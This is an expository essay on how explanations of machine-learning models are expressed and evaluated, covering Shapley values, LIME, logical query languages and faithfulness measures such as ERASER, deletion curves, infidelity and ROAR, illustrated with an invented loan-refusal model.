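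Claims about the power of technical language need some caution. In three experiments, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce earlier results suggesting that people rate an explanation more highly if it contains irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry terms in an explanation of something biological. They found no such effect even with some of the same materials.

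A label does more harm if it also stops people asking. Yudkowsky's *Semantic Stopsigns* begins with a child who asks where a rock came from. It came from a boulder, the boulder from a mountain, the mountain from the bones of the giant Ymir, and Ymir from the great abyss, Ginnungagap. When the child asks where the abyss came from, the answer is "Never ask that question." Yudkowsky takes the term "semantic stopsign" from Jonathan Wallace, who suggested that "God!" often works less as a claim than as a signal not to think any further. (Whether there is anything further to find is a separate question.)

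Yudkowsky's other examples are political. An acquaintance answered every question about how to regulate new technologies with "Liberal democracy!" and never asked how well democracies had dealt with equally hard problems. If someone had proposed handing the decisions to Coca-Cola, the acquaintance would have immediately asked why anyone should trust the company and whether it had handled such problems well before.

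This example suggests a test for whether a word is acting as a stopsign. You write down the most obvious question the answer raises, then replace the key word with something you neither admire nor fear and see whether you would now ask that question. If you would, and you hadn't thought of asking it about the original answer, the original word was probably a stopsign. For "carcinogen", the obvious question is how alcohol causes cancer, and a reader who wonders about that hasn't been stopped.

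Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every disliked answer as a stopsign, because whether a word is one depends on its effect on a particular person. One commenter objected that nobody has time to ask every question, so an answer should count as a stopsign only when someone refuses to consider the next question, not when they merely fail to. Choosing to leave a question for later is harmless, but requiring a refusal seems too strict, since someone who never notices the next question can't refuse to consider it.

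### Scientists and satisfying explanations

In 2026 a group of psychologists and other researchers debated whether scientists make the same mistakes. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that they do, and that a plausible and satisfying explanation can discourage them from looking deeper. (Keil is the co-discoverer of the illusion of explanatory depth.)

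One example from Shiffrin and colleagues is regression to the mean. Students who get extremely high marks in a midterm get less extreme marks, on average, in the final exam. The same thing happens whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated. An extreme first mark is usually due partly to luck, which is unlikely to be as good the second time. Saying that the students became complacent might well feel like a complete explanation, even though the pattern would occur without any complacency. Shiffrin and colleagues say that scientists still regularly propose causes for patterns of this kind.

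Correct predictions can also mislead. In the 1690s Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which was most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that the first was most likely (the chances are about 67%, 62% and 60%). He also explained why in words, but his explanation was wrong and would have given wrong answers to slightly different problems. For example, if the dice are loaded so that a six comes up a quarter of the time, the second result becomes more likely than the first (about 84% compared with 82%).

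In their reply to the essay, *Scientific Misunderstanding*, Kellen and Spektor (2026) accept that science is full of error and uncertainty but find this too general to be very useful. Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026) reply in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* that the essay's vagueness could encourage the illusions it describes. Myers and Chater (2026), in *Is the "Theory-theory" of Understanding a Mistake?*, go further than Shiffrin and colleagues by denying that understanding consists of having theories in one's head.

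Other replies questioned the standard. *What Understanding Is For* (Motz, Magliano and colleagues, 2026) argues that we should ask whether someone's understanding is adequate for its purpose, never whether it is complete. *The Scope of Inquiry and the Illusions of Low Expectations* (Koralus, Wang-Mascianica and Ragni, 2026) traces many illusions to scientists being unclear about the broader question behind their studies. A model that predicts well, for instance, may not be useful for deciding how to intervene. Both replies fit the view that an explanation is complete when it answers the question asked. They also suggest that the feeling of completeness is unreliable because it can come from answering an easier question.

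Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, agrees with Shiffrin and colleagues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, in that they leave out some causes. But calling them all illusions isn't very informative, so Heck would keep the word for narrower cases, such as scientists who ignore evidence against their explanation or don't realise how limited its scope is. Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t forget the world outside the lab*, describe a common example of the second, in which researchers overestimate how far their results apply outside the laboratory.

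Heck's remedy is to test explanations. Scientists often disagree about which explanation is best, but they agree much more easily that some are almost certainly wrong. So they should state an explanation precisely enough that it could fail, ideally as a formal model, and say where it is supposed to apply. They should also write down their predictions before seeing the data, which makes it harder to overlook a failure or to believe afterwards that they had expected it.

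This would have helped with Newton's verbal explanation, which gave the right answer for fair dice and could fail only on a new case. It is less decisive for most scientific explanations. Heck notes that a model can fit the data and still be wrong, and that when a prediction fails, a single study can't show whether the main idea or an extra assumption needed to test it is wrong.

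## Choosing a language that can say enough

The advice to state an explanation precisely enough that it could fail assumes there is a language that can express it. Explanations of AI models often lack one. Even when every number in an explanation is accurate, its language may have no way to express what readers need to know.

In 2018, the computer scientists Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec included "expressive power", the range of things a method's explanations can say, in a list of properties for judging explanations. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter that goes through the list, classes fidelity and stability as properties of individual explanations, but expressive power as a property of methods, like portability (the range of models a method works on) and the amount of computation needed. So choosing a method determines what its explanations can express,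 before anyone sees an output.

### One refusal in six languages

The invented loan model, which refuses scores above 0.50, gave 0.90 to the applicant with a low income (A), high debt (B) and a short credit history (C), and 0.10 to the reference applicant. The refusal looks like this in six languages:

| Language | Explanation | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | Low income 0.30, high debt 0.30, short credit history 0.20 | Whether any of these is enough for a refusal |
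| If-then rule | If income is low or debt is high, refuse | How much each feature adds to the score |
| Decision tree | Is income low? If so, refuse. If not, is debt high? If so, refuse. If not, approve. | The same, and income may look more important because it comes first |
| Counterfactual | Had both your income and your debt matched the reference applicant's, the model would have approved | Whether a low income would be enough with a longer credit history |
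| Example | The model also refused someone with a low income, little debt and a long credit history | The general pattern, which the reader has to guess |
| Prose | Your low income or your high debt would have been enough alone | Nothing here, but only because the wording is careful |

The familiar short counterfactual, "had your debt been lower, the model would have approved", would be false for this applicant, because lower debt would only reduce the score to 0.85.

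*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that attribution is only one narrow kind of explanation. Subhash and colleagues add that a list of attributions doesn't by itself provide a way to predict an output, whereas a rule or a tree does. But someone reading a rule may be unable to tell which condition mattered most, a weakness that also appears on Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's list.

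Rules and trees can express any combination of yes-or-no features, but they can get long. A tree with eight leaves could reproduce every score in the loan table, but it would be no easier to read than the table.

### Dividing up the score

The weighted sum above consists of Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, here 0.80.

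A simpler method is to remove one feature at a time and record how far the score falls. For the loan, this gives 0.05 for income, 0.05 for debt and 0.20 for credit history. The numbers add up to only 0.30, and they make credit history look most important even though it never causes a refusal.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, describe a purer case. Ask someone for the result of "1 or 1", and they answer 1. Hide the first value and they still answer 1, so it seems irrelevant. So does the second, for the same reason. (The method copes with some patterns that look harder. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, shows that it picks out the right three features when the output depends on whether an odd number of them are 1, because hiding any one leaves the model guessing.)

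The Shapley value of a feature is its average effect over all the orders in which one could add the features to the reference form. Three features have six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B, A, C | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| B, C, A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| C, A, B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| C, B, A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
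| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.30** | **0.20** |

Whichever of low income and high debt comes first adds 0.55, and the other adds only 0.05. The averages sum to 0.80, as they should. In general, if N is the set of all n features and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that doesn't contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

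Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole. Two features that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares, and a feature that never has any effect gets nothing. A feature's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each game.

In the "1 or 1" case, if both values are hidden and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the result is 1 is 3/4. The two values split the remaining 1/4, so each gets 1/8. The drawback is the amount of calculation. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the contributions from a sample of feature orders.

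### What the numbers leave out

A reader can't tell from the values 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 that low income or high debt alone is enough for a refusal. If a reader predicts decisions by starting from 0.10 and adding the values of the features present, low income alone and high debt alone each give 0.40. Both would be approvals, but the model scores each at 0.65 and refuses. This method gets the other six decisions right, while the rule "refuse if low income or high debt" gets all eight right.

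Even a very different model can have the same Shapley values. Suppose a second lender's model gives 0.15 for low income or high debt alone, 0.35 for either of them with a short credit history, and otherwise the same scores as the first. This lender refuses only people with both a low income and high debt. Whichever of those two factors is added first raises the score by 0.05, and the other raises it by 0.55, so the averages are again 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. Our applicant could get a loan from the second lender just by paying off the debt, which wouldn't work at the first, yet the two explanations are identical.

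A weighted sum with different weights can avoid this limit. Weights of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.20 on a base of 0.10 reproduce all eight of the first lender's decisions, although they give the applicant a score of 1.40 instead of 0.90.

But there are patterns that no weights can reproduce. Suppose a payment check raises an alarm if either the card or the delivery address is foreign, but not both. Call the base b, the two weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold t:

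1. A foreign card alone raises the alarm, and so does a foreign address alone. So b + w₁ > t and b + w₂ > t. Adding these gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 2t.
2. Neither raises no alarm, and nor do both together. So b ≤ t and b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. Adding these gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t.

The two results contradict each other, so there are no such weights.

### The best explanation in a class

LIME, the method that fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near one input, made the choice of language an explicit part of its definition. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of an input x as

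ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model and G is a class of simple models, such as weighted sums or decision trees. L measures how badly g matches f on altered versions of x, and πₓ gives more weight to the versions closest to x. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree. LIME searches for the g in G with the lowest L + Ω. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues used weighted sums and set the penalty to infinity for any sum with more than a fixed number of features.

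The formula can only find the most faithful explanation *in G*, which may not be very faithful. Suppose G contains every weighted sum of the three loan features, all eight combinations count equally, and there is no further penalty. The best fit by least squares again has weights of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, but with a base of 0.225. It gets all eight decisions right but misses every score by 0.125. Changing the weights can't fix this, because any weighted sum misses at least one score by 0.125 or more. A slightly richer class can fit every score exactly, using weights of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.20, a base of 0.10, and an extra term that subtracts 0.50 when income is low *and* debt is high.

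Looking only at very similar applications doesn't solve the problem either. If nearly all the weight went to applications that differ from the applicant's in at most one feature, LIME would give 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20 on a base of 0.60. These values fit the nearby applications perfectly, but they rank credit history first and imply that the model would refuse the reference applicant.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no short weighted sum that explains it faithfully. They also noted that an explanation's vocabulary can be too limited. LIME explains an image's label by which patches are present, so it can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", since the tint isn't in any particular patch. They suggested measuring how faithful several classes of explanation are for a given input and choosing between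 them, but left this for later work.

### The cost of asking precisely

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, start from the question instead. They treat a model rather like a database and provide a logical language, also called EXPLAINER, in which users specify the kind of explanation they want. It applies to models whose features and outputs are all yes or no. Its central notion is a sufficient reason, a set of the input's features that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. For the loan decision, some of the queries it can express have these answers:

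| Query | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason for the refusal? | Low income alone, or high debt alone |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Changing both income and debt |
| What is the largest change that would not? | Changing credit history and either income or debt |
| Which features are in every sufficient reason? | None |
| Which features are in some sufficient reason that has nothing to spare? | Low income and high debt |

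The answers would differ for the second lender, so these queries recover what the Shapley values left out. The last row excludes the short credit history, which had a Shapley value of 0.20. The two results don't conflict in this case, because the values divided up the score and the queries are about the decision. However, *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports yes-or-no classifiers for which Shapley values are misleading about which features matter more.

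An earlier query language, FOIL, can express that a sufficient reason has nothing to spare, but not that it is the smallest. The two can differ. If a model answers yes whenever the first two features are present or the last three are, an input with all five has two sufficient reasons with nothing to spare, and only the pair is smallest. Arenas and colleagues prove that no FOIL formula can define the smallest sufficient reason, even if the model is a decision tree. They therefore add a relation, ≺, which means "has fewer features than". With wAXp(x, y) for "y is a sufficient reason for the output on x", the definition fits on one line:

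mAXp(x, y) = wAXp(x, y) ∧ ∀z [ z ≺ y → ¬wAXp(x, z) ]

In words, y is a sufficient reason and nothing with fewer features is.

Adding vocabulary can only make queries harder to answer, and some FOIL queries were already too hard, even for decision trees. EXPLAINER therefore restricts how users can nest "there is" and "for every". With this restriction, a computer can check the answer to any given query with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. SAT solvers may be extremely slow in the worst case, but they have worked well on models of this kind. Finding an answer can be harder than checking one, so Arenas and colleagues define an even more limited language, Opt-FOIL, in which the number of calls needed to find an answer grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

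These guarantees require a model for which a computer can quickly check whether the output stays the same however the missing features are filled in. Decision trees qualify, but neural networks in general do not. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's output. If the network simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the number of checks grows at most in proportion to the number of features. If features interact, even in groups of a small fixed size, the problem is as hard as for networks in general and may need exponentially many checks. Attributions leave out these interactions, so the richer language takes the most computation in the cases where readers most need it.

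One of their remedies is a stricter test of sufficiency that examines each group of interacting features separately. It is much faster but can reject a sufficient set. In their example, an unfixed feature belongs to two groups. If it is 0, the groups contribute −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2, so the total is always 1. The stricter test lets the feature be 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, gets a total of −4, and rejects the set. Any set that passes is sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

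### Loose prose and stricter substitutes

Prose can express any of the answers above, and readers need no training to understand it. But it is harder to check because, according to *NeuroFaith* (2025), it is free-form, unlike more structured explanations such as attributions and counterfactuals.

Suppose the lender writes, "We refused you because of your finances, particularly your income." It isn't clear whether "finances" includes the credit history. "Particularly" might mean that income mattered more than debt, which is false, or it might only introduce an example. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) splits texts like this into single claims and checks each one. This helps, but someone must first decide which claims the sentence makes.

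Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran into this difficulty with GPT-4's descriptions of individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, in the older language model GPT-2 XL. One description was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations", which is a practical case of the explanatory regress.

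Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions that had scored highly on an earlier automatic measure, leaving out test sentences that were too ambiguous to classify. On average, the neurons responded to only 64% of the texts that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the texts that the neurons responded to. Vague wording can't be the only reason for these results, but it makes errors easier to miss. Huang and colleagues would prefer explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language.

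*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language of this kind for describing the patterns of activity that stand for concepts inside a language model. A description can refer to an exact string, a word in all its forms or a category such as colours, and can combine these, as in "a time followed by 'p.m.'". The descriptions were about as accurate as prose and shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that write prose. They were also more consistent. Given different sample texts for the same pattern, the program that writes the descriptions produced an identical one 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the prose methods. This consistency makes it easier to notice when two parts of a model do the same job.

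Descriptions in the strict language sometimes left out too much. One pattern responded to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its description was just the category "musician", so a reader would wrongly expect it to respond to "guitarist". Boggust and colleagues suggest extending the language to specify a musician's name, which prose can already do.

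## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

An explanation can use a rich enough language and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. People can't tell whether an explanation is accurate unless they already understand how the model reached its output, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with the features that human annotators marked as important has the same flaw, because when a model gets something wrong for a silly reason, a faithful explanation should look silly to people.

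An explanation can help people do better work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they tend to trust the model at the right times, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

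Tests of faithfulness therefore have to query the model. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests that researchers use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if its explanation changes a lot when the input and output hardly change.
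- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Removing the parts that an explanation calls important should then change the output.

None of these assumptions is safe. The first fails if one program looks up the eight scores of the invented loan model in a table and another computes them from weights, because the two would agree on every application but work differently. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) points out that an explanation that is always the same is perfectly stable, so an explanation can easily pass tests based on the second assumption without reflecting how the model works. The loan model violates the third assumption because the effect of a low income depends on whether debt is high.

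Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will misrepresent the model on some input, and a critic who looks hard enough can refute any method with a counterexample. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". It would be more useful to know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or range of inputs. For example, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

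The measures below do give a number rather than a verdict, though none comes with a threshold for "faithful enough". They apply to attributions and rationales, and they all work by changing the model's input. (Prose explanations and proposed circuits need other tests.)

### Keeping or removing a rationale

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets for language models, proposed two measures for rationales. Let s(x) be the model's score for its original output on input x, and let R be the rationale:

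sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

The first measure checks whether the model could reach the same output from the rationale alone, so a low number is good. The second checks whether the model needed the rationale, so a high number is good. (The names are confusing, because a rationale with a *low* sufficiency score is the more sufficient one.)

For the refused loan applicant, s(x) is 0.90, and removing a feature means resetting it to the approved reference applicant's value. The explanation "low income" has a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 and a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Some other rationales do as follows:

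| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income (A) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Short credit history (C) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A and high debt (B) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Low income does better than short credit history on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. Keeping only low income preserves most of the score, but removing it changes little because the high debt remains. The best two-feature rationale also depends on the measure. It is A and C for sufficiency, and A and B for comprehensiveness.

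The last row shows a weakness in both measures. Naming every feature gives the best possible result on both, and adding an irrelevant feature to a rationale never makes either result worse. Subhash and colleagues note that a scientist looking for leads may tolerate some false positives because they can weed them out later. A loan applicant can't weed them out, and neither measure would protect the applicant from them.

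A fair comparison therefore needs rationales of equal length. When a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, compute the measures for each and average them. They also include a random ranking as a baseline. On film reviews, LIME's rankings had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 and sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings.

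Their results also show how much plausibility and faithfulness can differ. On reports of medical trials, a ranking from the model's attention weights matched human annotations far better than a random one did (0.506 against 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its comprehensiveness was about the same (−0.002 against −0.001). However, the model did poorly on this task, and DeYoung and colleagues found that the measures hardly distinguish between rankings in such cases.

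### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced two measures in *RISE* that test a whole ranking. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they wanted to keep human judgement out of the test.

To draw a deletion curve, testers remove the pixels in order of importance, a few at a time, and plot the model's score after each step. A good ranking makes the score collapse early, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from an image with almost no information and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is better. With n equal steps and scores s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the area is

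(1/n) × Σ (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ)/2, summed over k = 1, …, n

Here are three rankings of the loan features:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.90, 0.85, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10, 0.65, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.62 |
| A, C, B | 0.90, 0.85, 0.65, 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10, 0.65, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.67 |
| C, A, B | 0.90, 0.70, 0.65, 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.55 |

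The first ranking follows the Shapley values, with the tie between A and B broken arbitrarily. The second starts from the approved form and adds, at each step, the feature that raises the score most. The third comes from removing one feature at a time. The second ranking is the best of the three on insertion and the worst on deletion.

Researchers still use these curves, often by combining them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. For the loan, this gives 0.07, 0 and −0.07, which makes the first ranking look clearly best and hides the disagreement between the two measures.

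### Predicting how much the score will change

Sufficiency and the curves use only the ranking of the features, but an attribution also gives them numbers. Yeh and colleagues test the numbers with a measure called infidelity:

INFD = E[ (φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses. Multiplying each attribution by the change in its feature and adding up the results (φ·I) gives the change in score the attributions predict. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, so zero is perfect.

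Suppose we write 1 for each unfavourable feature on the loan form and 0 for the reference value, and compare two attributions. The Shapley values are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, and the effects of removing one feature at a time are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20. If the test removes one feature at a time, the second list has an infidelity of zero by construction, and the Shapley values have an infidelity of (0.25² + 0.25² + 0²)/3, or about 0.04. If the test removes all three features at once, the score falls by 0.80. The Shapley values add up to 0.80, so their infidelity is zero, while the second list adds up to 0.30 and has an infidelity of 0.50², or 0.25.

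Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For one-at-a-time removal, the best explanation is the list of single-feature effects. If the changes are tiny, it approaches the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. With a suitable weighting of groups of features, it is the Shapley value. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that methods whose numbers always sum to the total change pass the all-at-once test trivially. A list that assigned the entire 0.80 to credit history would also pass.

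### What can spoil a test

The loan table contains the model's true score for every combination, and each combination is a form that a real applicant could submit. Images and texts are harder to test. A photograph with a thousand grey holes in it is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the score falls, the holes may have removed something the model relied on, or the model may perform poorly on any photograph with holes.

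*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new model trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was apparently still there, but the original model couldn't use it.

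They therefore proposed a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered images, five for each percentage.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of models trained after random removal. If the method finds important pixels, accuracy should fall faster than it does for random ones.

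The three basic methods Hooker and colleagues tested did as badly as random removal or worse. Some ways of averaging many noisy versions of an explanation did much better. They also checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless features.

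ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model, which isn't the model that the explanation was about. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. If a lender retrained its model without income, the new model might learn to use job titles instead and be just as accurate, even though the old model had relied on income. ROAR seems better suited to finding which parts of a dataset are informative than to explaining a single loan refusal. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR has a persistent bias in favour of blurry explanations.

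Testers who don't retrain the model must still choose a replacement for the removed features. Petsiuk and colleagues used flat colour for deletion but a blurred image for insertion. Restoring an oval patch to a plain background can lead a classifier to label the image a balloon, and blur reduces this risk. But blurring small patches doesn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can infer what was there.

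These choices affect which method ranks highest. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on the replacement. They also proved that this can happen even when the model is a weighted sum. For example, suppose the output is x₁ + 3x₂, with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 10, while setting x₂ to zero changes it by only 3. But adding the same small amount of noise to either input changes the output three times as much for x₂ as for x₁.

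Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because the starting image is so unfamiliar to the model that a method does well mainly by making it look normal again quickly. Highly unfamiliar images contributed 80% of the insertion score. Picard and colleagues found that every existing replacement either left information in the image or made it look strange. They propose generating an image for each model that sets the features in its second-to-last layer to zero. This improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar, but some trade-off remains.

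A developer could also exploit the unfamiliar inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects the cut-down texts used in ERASER's tests and treats them differently from ordinary ones. On the medical trial reports, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of *random* rationales from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's task score stayed at 58.2. A high comprehensiveness score is therefore weak evidence when the person reporting it had a reason to want one.

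### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests explanations without removing anything. Its premise is that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. For the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a gradient explanation is the pair (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, either all together or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. The second test retrains the model on data with shuffled labels, so that it can't learn anything real about the classes.

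According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their explanations did not depend on the model's weights or its training data, although both methods had done well on other measures. They were presumably tracing the outlines of objects in the image, which look convincing whatever the model does.

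*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that this result depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passes the test on specially built pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the correct label. Passing doesn't prove much, because a method that ranked the features in exactly the wrong order would also change when the weights did. The test remains in use as a minimum requirement, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* runs a version of it on 100 images.

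### Training the model for the test

If the problem is that models never saw the altered inputs, developers could include such inputs in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model, Steerling-8B, that is trained this way from the start. During training, a marker meaning "nothing here" replaces random words, and the model learns to restore them. When a tester later uses the same marker to remove a word, the altered input resembles those the model was trained on.

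Madsen and colleagues build this into their definition of faithfulness, which requires both "agreement" and "validity". Agreement means the attribution predicts the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance. Validity means the model's training covered those changes. This definition comes close to the graded criterion that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, since the tolerance and the range of changes can both vary. Some of the same researchers had earlier used the idea when fine-tuning existing models. The loss in performance seems moderate. Steerling-8B, which also has other constraints meant to make it interpretable, scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

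This looks like the best available solution to the problem of unfamiliar inputs, at least for people who can train their own model, but they still have to choose which changes to test. Steerling-8B's input attributions measure the effect of removing one word at a time. Removing one entry at a time from the loan form would miss the joint effect of low income and high debt, even if the model had been trained on thousands of half-empty forms.

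### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. Their proof is a single example. A model has four yes-or-no features, all present, and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They also specify the scores for pairs of features: 1 if only features 1 and 2 are present, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. They then compare three attributions, using each one's two highest features as its rationale:

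| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. For example, the first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its sufficiency is very poor because features 1 and 2 achieve almost nothing without the others. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the conflict doesn't come from strange model behavior. It also doesn't come from unfamiliar inputs or bad estimates, because the example specifies every score it uses.

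To find out where such disagreements come from, Shanklin and colleagues write every measure in the same form:

Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

The *comparisons* ν are the altered inputs that the test sets against the original. The *assessment* ℓ determines what counts as a good response from the model, and the *aggregation* 𝒜 turns the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight existing measures in this way, including these five:

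| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infidelity | Chosen changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted change, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features, all the same size, reset to reference values | The fall in score, paired with the group's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The fall in score | Mean (of one comparison) |
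| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The fall in score, with a minus sign | Mean (of one comparison) |
| Insertion | The top features, restored step by step | The score | Mean |

There are three ways to interpret these differences. People who use different measures might disagree about what faithfulness is. They might agree on the general idea but fill in the details it leaves open in different ways. Or they might be trying to measure the same quantity and making different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue mainly for the second interpretation, and say that faithfulness is "incompletely specified".

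They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so we can assess it only once we know what an explanation claims. A rationale doesn't tell us this. "Because of your low income" might mean that a low income was enough for the refusal, or that the refusal depended on it. For our applicant, the first claim is true and the second is false. Sufficiency roughly tests the first claim and comprehensiveness the second, so their different results aren't surprising. We need to know which claim the reader will take the explanation to make, not which test measures faithfulness correctly, and that depends on how the reader will use the explanation.

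### Reasons for refusing credit

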